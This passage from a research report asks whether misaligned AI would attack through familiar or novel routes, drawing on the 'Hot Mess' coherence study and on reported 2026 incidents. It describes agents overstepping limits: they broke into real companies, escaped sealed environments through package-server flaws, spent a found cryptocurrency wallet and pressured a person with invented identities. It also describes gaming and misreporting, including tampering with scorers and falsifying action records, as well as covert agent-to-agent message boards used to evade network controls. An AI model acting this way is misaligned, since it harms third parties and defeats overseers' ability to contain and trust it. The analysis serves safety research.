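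Christiano points out that Yudkowsky accepts that an AI may invent attacks nobody can describe today, but is much less willing to accept that future researchers may invent defences nobody can describe today. The criticism is fair, but it leaves open which side would discover more and whether the defenders would be in time.

Christiano also concedes in a footnote that an AI might exploit facts people don't know to tamper with the sensors they use to check on it, and that people might not recognise the tampering even after studying the plan for a very long time. So he accepts that unforeseeable methods are possible, but he thinks less exotic dangers will probably come first.

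### Can anyone test a prediction without a path?

The prediction that an AI will use a route nobody has thought of can be hard to refute. If defenders close a hundred known routes, a believer can say that the AI would use another. If an AI does harm with a stolen password, the believer can say that it wasn't capable enough for a cleverer method. Christiano makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky's forecasts, which often apply only at some later stage of AI development. He says this makes Yudkowsky's track record "impossible to assess".

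The chess comparison provides part of an answer, because someone who predicts that Deep Blue will win has made a testable claim without naming a single move. The claim would be wrong if Deep Blue lost most of its games. The same person would forecast RandomBlue's individual moves in the same way but expect a very different result.

Overseers could run a similar test on AI agents in a sealed-off environment. They would list every route they can think of, block them all, and see whether the agent still reaches a forbidden goal. If Yudkowsky is right, more capable agents should succeed more often, at least in a rich enough environment. If they didn't, that would be evidence against his argument, and getting it wouldn't require anyone to guess the unforeseen routes in advance.

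But no experiment can safely test the most extreme claim, that a superintelligence would defeat all of humanity. MIRI argues in its list that people must succeed on the first critical try, because a failure at that point would kill everyone. Christiano agrees, but thinks people can learn something useful from experiments before then.

The objection that these claims can't be tested is therefore strong against confident predictions about superintelligence, but much weaker against the claim that defenders' lists are incomplete. The chess comparison supports the confident predictions less than it seems to, because Deep Blue's opponents had records of its earlier games, but nobody has a record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence.

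### Do failing systems pursue a plan at all?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a misaligned AI would keep pursuing a goal and search for ways to reach it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI systems fail in this way, by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or behave like a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

To distinguish these, they gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

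error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is near 0 if the model always fails the same way and near 1 if its failures are inconsistent.

In the coding tasks, each automated test scored 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose the code passes a given test in 24 of 30 attempts. The average squared error is 0.2, since a fifth of attempts fail. The average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target of 1, so bias² is 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2, or 80%.

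Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one example of incoherence, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time the researchers asked it about being disconnected.

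Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so it is difficult to tell which of the two causes the incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to settle the conclusion. But when the Anthropic researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts were substantially more incoherent despite similar accuracy, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result.

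The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this result was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the models learned the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably over many steps.

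Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a long secret plan would often fail, and an AI would do better with short attacks using familiar steps.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model that almost never made mistakes could score very high if its few mistakes were inconsistent, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The coding example supports him, because error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test equals the pass rate. A model whose code passed in only 3 of 30 attempts would score 10%, compared with 80% for the much better model in the example.

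He also argues that in most of the experiments on model size, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that the paper largely assumes away systems that deliberately deceive people. In reply, the paper's team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and promised a revision. They added that the experiments had studied only one kind of coherence, the consistency of errors across repeated attempts.

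Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, expects measurements of how errors change with scale to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. That is reasonable when the measured behaviour is similar to the behaviour being predicted. But these experiments mostly measured mistakes on tasks with a known correct answer, and a misaligned AI that deliberately chose a harmful action would not be making that kind of mistake.

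Inconsistent methods can also serve a consistent goal. Ten burglars who each choose a different window are hard to predict, but they all want to get into the house. If an AI tried a different route on every run, defenders would see a lot of variation, even if every run had the same purpose.

An AI could make its plans more reliable by comparing several drafts. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. In the coding example, averaging four results would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04. But this works less well for actions in the world than for plans, because an attacker cannot undo a failed login that has already set off an alarm.

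The experiments therefore give some reason to doubt that the AI models of 2025 could have carried out long, unfamiliar plans. They are weaker evidence that any harm would have been foreseen, because an agent that loses track of its task could, without any plan, delete the wrong records or combine two permissions in a way nobody had considered.

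## What routes have AI agents taken when they crossed boundaries?

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems that nobody had told them to attack. These cases show which routes agents took when they went beyond their instructions, unlike the attacks that people launched with AI agents. But most of the agents were doing hacking exercises, which shaped what they did.

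### Claude's open path to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of the company's Claude models. In six of them, a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of those runs hit the same organisation, and the other two each hit a different one.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online, so the models didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

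The models also broke in through simple weaknesses, such as poor passwords and services that required no login, and Anthropic says they found no complex flaws. Even so, the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

The three incidents involved three different models, which behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model, had trouble reaching its simulated target and then found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the systems were real but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

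Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the security company's network.

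The third model, which Anthropic was using only for internal research, could not reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that the three incidents weren't designed as a comparison. The models saw different clues at different points, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

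Mythos 5 also put a lot of effort into an ordinary obstacle, which suggests that an agent can be very persistent without doing anything inventive. It needed an email address to open an account at the registry, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free number, tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, and finally found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

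### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from each other. It had closed their direct route to the internet but let them download software through an internal package server, which ran a product called Artifactory. The agents got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

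The first step was the message board mentioned at the start of this report, which began in May. During training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking for it, and other agents found the note and added their own. OpenAI says the agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because it had given them a shared login for downloading software.

In late June, agents found a new flaw in how the server checked credentials and used it to become administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI then switched to a new server, withdrew the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed testing on 7 July.

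The agents had a new message board by the next day. This time they wrote their messages in the names of folders, which they could create with the minimal permissions needed to install software. On 9 July an agent tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got around them by exploiting another previously unknown flaw in the package server.

Outside, the agents found easier openings. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left a testing application accessible without a login, and the agents took it over as a base. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Some agents requested access to private datasets and received it, but others got no reply or wanted datasets they had no way to request.

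On 11 July the agents found flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. A malicious dataset could make the company's servers reveal files, and soon afterwards the agents could run commands there. They then collected credentials and moved into connected systems. Within 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrative access to several groups of servers. The company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes this stage as "a standard escalation shape".

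When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but not whose system it was. OpenAI identified whose it was on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

The number of agents involved was unusually large. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

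Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, most of which seem not to have advanced the attack. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's account of a successful path hidden among thousands of failed ones.

OpenAI describes several zero-days in the package server, Artifactory. Release notes from Artifactory's maker list eight flaws credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). The agents may not have used all eight, because OpenAI has since used its models to search its own infrastructure for flaws and may have found some of them that way.

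OpenAI also reports an incident on 19 July, separate from the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents inside its own network found a publicly known Linux flaw on their machine. They downloaded an existing exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. Agents in the same environment had already found several new flaws, but these agents used a published one.

### Why the agents passed up an easy cheat

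Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the right answer to any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have got a perfect score by submitting those answers, so they did not need to attack anyone to pass their tests.

The agents held back because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, although OpenAI was not running that check. They therefore spent days on much harder projects, such as replacing the target programs with easier ones, interfering with the scoring and falsifying the records of their own actions.

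The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although the company had inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions. The researchers examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. These numbers are approximate because an AI model sorted the agents and the researchers had no time to check its work carefully.

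In the scoring model earlier in this report, an attacker avoids a route when detection is likely and would have serious consequences for the attacker. The agents reasoned in much the same way, but they wrongly estimated that the easy cheat would probably fail, so they chose methods that were harder, more original and far more harmful. Predicting an AI's route therefore requires considering its beliefs about its overseers, which may be mistaken.

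This also complicates the advice to watch familiar routes closely. The threat of a check stopped the agents from using the simplest cheat, but it didn't make them give up. That cheat would only have made some of OpenAI's test results inaccurate.

The agents turned down another easy route because one of them considered it social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. A different agent had discovered that the application they had taken over held email credentials, and it considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the others for consent, one vetoed the idea, and it obeyed.

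Agents that were using stolen credentials to break into a company refused to send a polite email. Neither expectation about misaligned AI accounts for this. A plausible explanation is that training had discouraged some kinds of misconduct more effectively than others. If so, an AI's choice of route would depend partly on which kinds it had learned to avoid.

Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, but such scruples rarely kept them from joining the attack. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

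The cooperation among these 700 agents over a few days is some evidence for the weakest premise in Karnofsky's takeover scenario, that huge numbers of AI systems could coordinate without any of them warning people. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But about 95% of the agents were copies of one model, all were trying to pass the same kind of test, and they had no obvious way to contact anyone. Their coordination also sometimes broke down into conflict, and it was still very far from a secret plan shared by hundreds of millions of AIs.

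### Smaller cases, and thousands under review

Agents from Google, Meta and Anthropic also crossed boundaries in tests. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, all three companies traced their incidents to misconfigured testing environments that were connected to the internet. Meta's model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Irregular set up both Meta's and Anthropic's tests, so these incidents are not fully independent examples.

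The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in one AISI study. This rate is hard to compare with Anthropic's six in 141,006 because Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations.

In one AISI test, Mythos 5 used the kind of manipulation that OpenAI's agents had rejected. Its task was to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware for a software project, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from this attack, even after telling it that the developers were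 real. Mythos 5 therefore responded to a blocked route with a very old form of manipulation, unlike OpenAI's agents, which had used new software flaws.

Some agents exceeded their limits during more ordinary work. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four cases from June that OpenAI disclosed in October:

- A model searching for public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data.
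- Another wanted hospital data from a government website. The site blocked its request, and the model kept trying until it found a way around the controls.
- A third found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it on something it needed for its task. It reasoned that the owner had probably abandoned the funds.
- A fourth used outside services to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. It kept developing this method after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over.

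Other agents caused trouble without defeating any security. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On one page, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The agents could do this because they had web access and the forms were open to everyone.

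Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* reports that the research group Transluce found failed attempts to hack a US Education Department website and the Canadian national archive. Transluce said the first appeared to come from OpenAI's agents, but it was not confident about the second.

The published cases are a small part of what the companies are examining. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. By October OpenAI had publicly listed 19 incidents. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had found or published them months later.

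Many of the tens of thousands of incidents under review may turn out to be harmless, like the visits OpenAI's agents made to public pages of the US Census Bureau. The companies have described only a few cases in detail, probably the most striking ones, so it is too early to count how often agents used each kind of route.

### Classifying the steps

The table sorts the incidents' main steps by how novel each one was. The companies did not use these categories, so some entries are matters of judgement.

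| Incident | Step | Degree of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Internet connection left open by mistake | Known weakness |
| Anthropic's tests | Weak passwords, missing logins and exposed credentials | Known weakness |
| Anthropic's tests | Malicious package that other systems trusted | Known weakness |
| Anthropic's tests | Injection flaw in a company's application | New instance |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Package server used as a message board | Unforeseen use |
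| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Flaws in the package server | New instance |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Exposed credentials and an application without a login | Known weakness |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Flaws in the processing of datasets | New instance |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Public datasets used to pass commands to captured machines | Unforeseen use |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Credentials collected inside and reused on connected systems | Known weakness |
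| OpenAI's own network | Published flaw in Linux | Known weakness |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Invented identities used to pressure a person | Known weakness |
| Meta's test | Flaw in an outside service | Known weakness or new instance |
| OpenAI's later disclosures | Cryptocurrency wallet that the agent had found in public | Known weakness |
| OpenAI's later disclosures | Public wiki pages used as message boards | Unforeseen use |
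| Anthropic's October report | Forms submitted with web access broader than the task needed | Known weakness |

None of these steps clearly exploited a new class of weakness. The flaws in Artifactory and at Hugging Face were new, but they were of familiar kinds, such as failing to check a credential or trusting data supplied by an outsider. The message board comes closest to a new class, because OpenAI had not expected separate agents to find each other through a package server. But computer scientists have written about hidden channels between supposedly isolated programs since the 1970s.

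Anthropic's research model used an injection flaw, and Anthropic calls the technique basic and well known. The flaw still counts as a new instance if the company that ran the application didn't know about it. In that case the whole path is novel in the weakest sense, even though a routine security test would probably have found the flaw.

Elastic, a security software company, describes the techniques in recent attacks by AI agents as conventional. That is fair for most of the individual steps, but it overlooks how the OpenAI agents worked together. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". When an agent found something useful, it posted it, and hundreds of others could build on it within hours. A defender could have understood each weakness separately and still not expected the agents to build on each other's findings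 this way.

### Familiar where open, new where closed?

The cases suggest that an agent looks for new weaknesses only when it can't use familiar ones. Anthropic's models had an open connection to the internet and used basic techniques, while OpenAI's agents had no direct connection and found zero-days.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tests differed in other ways. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough computing power to run for days, and unintentionally set some of them impossible tasks. Agents with impossible tasks had much more reason to try to cross boundaries than agents with solvable ones. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever answered correctly. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

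Comparisons within the OpenAI case are more convincing, since the models and tasks stayed much the same. An agent tried an ordinary internet connection and exploited a new flaw only after network controls blocked it. When the agents lost their first message board, they built another out of folder names. At Hugging Face, they used exposed credentials and ordinary requests before they found the flaws in its dataset software. The agents that exploited the published Linux flaw also fit the rule.

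Similarly, OpenAI's review of the research model's training found that the model increasingly probed its surroundings for weaknesses as training went on, and most often when the tools it expected were missing or broken. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy from the previous section. The folder names are an especially clear example because the replacement was so close to what OpenAI had just removed.

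There are three awkward exceptions. The agents wrongly thought the simplest cheat was closed to them. An agent vetoed emailing the researcher, although that route was open. And the agent that kept working on its internet connection after its task was over didn't need a new route.

The first two exceptions fit the view that an agent uses familiar routes that it believes are open and is willing to use. The third is harder to explain. It may be a habit learned in training, because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a reward. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that such rewards may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

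If so, an AI trained on many blocked tasks could learn to look for unusual routes even when a familiar one would work. Agents would still usually take familiar routes when those were open and look for new ones only when they were closed, but developers could not rely on this pattern in a model whose training had rewarded break-outs.

### How far the evidence extends to an AI with lasting aims

Most of these agents were doing what someone had asked, at least to begin with. In a capture-the-flag exercise, agents are told to break into something, so it isn't surprising that they used hacking techniques. The companies had also switched off the safeguards they use in their products. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products.

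Agents have also crossed boundaries outside hacking exercises, getting into an internal system while looking for public information and spending someone else's cryptocurrency. The disclosures of these incidents are brief, so it is hard to tell how unusual the agents' methods were.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own in any of its three July incidents, and it considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic was judging its own models, but its description of what happened supports this view fairly well. The possible exception is Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was real.

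OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. The agents were trying to pass a test by means that OpenAI would have rejected, so they meet this report's definition of misaligned AI. But their aim was narrow and would have lost most of its importance once the tests were over, so their behaviour is poor evidence about an AI that pursues a goal for years and can wait to achieve it.

The agents also had little reason to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often tried to avoid automatic checks that blocked them, but only rarely and weakly considered how to avoid human notice. They overloaded a server, posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and made thousands of failed attempts on another company's systems. An AI that expected to be retrained or deleted if anyone noticed would probably have rejected most of these actions.

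But a misaligned AI might not have had to be much more careful. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' activity in June and let the test continue. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't find it until it went looking in July. If agents that barely tried to hide could go unnoticed for weeks or months, an AI with more at stake might judge that ordinary weaknesses were safe enough to use.

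The investigations have gaps. The METR and Redwood team had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made errors, and the team could not rule out that they had misled it. The team also did not examine whether OpenAI's agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

The largest gap in the evidence from 2026 concerns agents that misuse access they already have. The year's incidents provide much more evidence about agents that break into systems. Anthropic's July review searched for runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and Hugging Face noticed an intrusion into its servers. Neither would have detected an agent that stayed within its permissions and quietly did its job badly, or passed information to someone who should not have it.

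## Are AI systems finding new kinds of flaw, or more flaws of known kinds?

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents clearly exploited a new class of flaw, although OpenAI's agents did use zero-days to reach Hugging Face. Perhaps familiar classes were enough, or perhaps the agents couldn't have found a new one. The difference matters because an AI that can find new classes might start using them against better defences. The best evidence on whether AI models can find new classes comes from people who have asked them to search real software for flaws.

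### What the searches have found

In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The researchers had shown the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for any remaining related problems. It found a memory-safety flaw, the most common kind on Stone's list of zero-days from 2021.

By April 2026 the searches were much broader. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers put each program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and asked Mythos to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then worked on different files, reading the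 code, guessing what might be wrong and running the program to check. A final copy reviewed each report and filtered out minor problems.

The table sorts some of their findings by kind.

| Software | What was wrong | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | A missing range check and a number too large for its space let outsiders crash the machine | Faulty arithmetic and memory handling |
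| FFmpeg, which processes video | The program could confuse a placeholder with a real value and write outside its memory | Memory corruption |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | The program copied in more data than it had room for | Memory corruption |
| Cryptography libraries | Programmers had made mistakes when implementing the algorithms | Implementation error |
| Web applications | Faulty checks let people log in without a password or make themselves administrators | Logic error |

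Security researchers have long known about all these kinds of flaw. The OpenBSD flaw, which had been there for 27 years, is subtle because it depends on two mistakes that would normally do no harm, but an ordinary range check would have prevented it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the FFmpeg flaw was 16 years old and that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

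One finding was closer to an unforeseen use. The core of the Linux operating system deliberately reveals a detail of its memory layout, which an attacker could use to bypass a defence that depends on keeping the layout secret. This isn't a new class of flaw either, since such leaks are a standard concern in security.

Mythos was also good at combining flaws. A single flaw often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as reading a piece of memory. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos combined two, three or four Linux flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to build complete attacks concerned them most. But even after several thousand scans, Mythos couldn't take over a Linux machine from outside, because Linux has several layers of defence.

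### How many of the findings are real?

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let software makers use Mythos on their own code. On 22 May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Far fewer had reached the people who could fix them. According to company figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by the same date, and 97 of those flaws had a known fix.

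The security company VulnCheck checked the totals again in September.

| Status of Anthropic's findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed in total | 26,153 |
| Entered in Anthropic's disclosure ledger | 2,736 |
| Reported to the maintainer, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| In the ledger but apparently not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicates | 2 |

Anthropic had withdrawn 9% of the findings in the ledger, more than maintainers had fixed. A fix is better evidence of a flaw than an AI model's report, because it usually means that somebody who knows the software agreed there was a problem. But a finding without a fix may still be real, since organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that everyone agrees on.

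Carlini and colleagues confirm reported flaws in two other ways. For memory flaws, they use a tool that detects when a program misuses its memory. They sent Firefox's developers 112 memory flaws that an earlier model had found, and all were real. They also hired security professionals, who reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Logic flaws are harder to confirm because there is no equivalent of the memory tool for them.

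In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier calls the project a fantastic public relations move, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and finds it "fishy" that so few of the flaws have been patched. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details, though it has a good reason to, because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Anthropic has published digital fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it had them, but until then outsiders have to take most of the total number of flaws on trust.

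There is less disagreement about the kinds of flaw AI systems find than about the number. Irregular found a similar mixture in its work with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The zero-days Astra found included memory corruption in a database and in part of a browser. Another zero-day let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, an old kind of permission error.

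### Why a new class would be hard to recognise

None of these findings is a credible example of a new class of flaw. AI systems are finding new instances of known classes, often in code that people had examined for years. This doesn't show that they can't find new classes, for several reasons.

The searches favoured known kinds of flaw from the start. Carlini and colleagues mainly describe memory flaws, partly because their tool can confirm them and partly because their team knows how to exploit them. No such tool would exist for a kind of flaw that nobody had described, and a reviewer might dismiss a report of one as a false alarm.

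Human researchers also rarely find new classes of flaw. Suppose they find one for every 10,000 flaws, an invented but not absurd figure. An equally inventive model would find two or three among Anthropic's 26,153 findings. Among the 202 that maintainers have fixed, which Anthropic can discuss more safely, the average would be 0.02. The lack of a published example is therefore what we would expect even if the model were as inventive as human experts.

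On the other hand, an AI company would have a strong commercial reason to announce a new class of flaw, at least in general terms. Anthropic publicised the age, number and severity of its findings but didn't announce a new class, which is modest evidence that it hadn't recognised one among them by then.

Anyone who announced a new kind of flaw would have to show that earlier defences don't work against it. The Spectre processor flaws, which researchers published in January 2018, are a good example. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and an attacker can use the traces of those guesses to work out secret data. A program with no ordinary programming mistakes could leak its secrets this way, so checking the program more carefully wasn't enough. Yet researchers had been extracting secrets from the timing of computers since the 1990s, and someone could reasonably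 call Spectre an extension of that work.

A discovery is only partly the model's if a person chose the target, suggested the approach and recognised that an odd result was important. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a good way to avoid this problem. In some of OpenAI's tests of Astra, human experts supervised the work and checked the findings but were not allowed to suggest research ideas.

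Some findings are hard to foresee but not new in kind. When AISI had models examine its own computing platform, they found a misconfiguration that an attacker could exploit only by linking five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. If each step was a familiar weakness, though, the path was still not a new kind of flaw.

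### What OpenAI's "Critical" level requires

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things:

- With the help of tools but no human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
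- Devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

A model could meet the first condition by finding only new instances of known kinds of flaw. The second condition sounds closer to requiring a new kind, but a strategy can be novel just because it combines known weaknesses in an unusual order.

The designation is therefore evidence that OpenAI considers Astra extremely capable, but it is very little evidence about whether Astra can discover new classes of flaw. The tests are also less decisive than the label may suggest. In one of OpenAI's supervised tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser, but Socket reports that the investigators later found that the tested version lacked some of the public version's protections. Irregular found that Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges and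 had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI may have had other evidence, and it has good reason to be cautious when deciding which safeguards a model needs.

### A hardened network with no planted route

Three months later, AISI published a test that resembles the second condition more closely. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. The network had separate parts for office work, management and research. The models began with a computer on the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI had planted a route for the models to find in earlier tests, but not in this one.

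Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

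The strongest evidence so far of originality in AI attacks comes from AISI. It says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and on detailed knowledge of operating systems, and they devised new techniques when they got stuck.

A new technique doesn't necessarily exploit a new class of flaw, however. The attackers who built a small computer out of an image format in 2021 had an extraordinary technique, but it exploited a well-known kind of mistake. AISI also compared this kind of behaviour with its own earlier tests, none of which had produced it. Doing something new in those tests is much easier than doing something no security researcher has thought of.

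The network was also easier to attack than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Software watched for attacks, but no human defenders did. So the most impressive attack benefited from an ordinary misconfiguration that the network's builders had overlooked.

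Peter Haigh of the NCSC responded to AISI's results the day they came out, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also expects openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027, because they trail the leading ones by four to six months.

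Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's warning that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

Haigh's advice consists almost entirely of familiar measures, such as removing unnecessary internet access, protecting administrators' accounts and fixing flaws within hours instead of days, and he acknowledges that none of it is new. This doesn't show that he expects attacks through familiar weaknesses, since he could hardly tell companies how to fix a kind of flaw that nobody has described. Some of his other advice, such as watching for intruders and being ready to isolate and restore systems, would help whatever route an attacker used.

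### Real attacks, and the forecast to 2028

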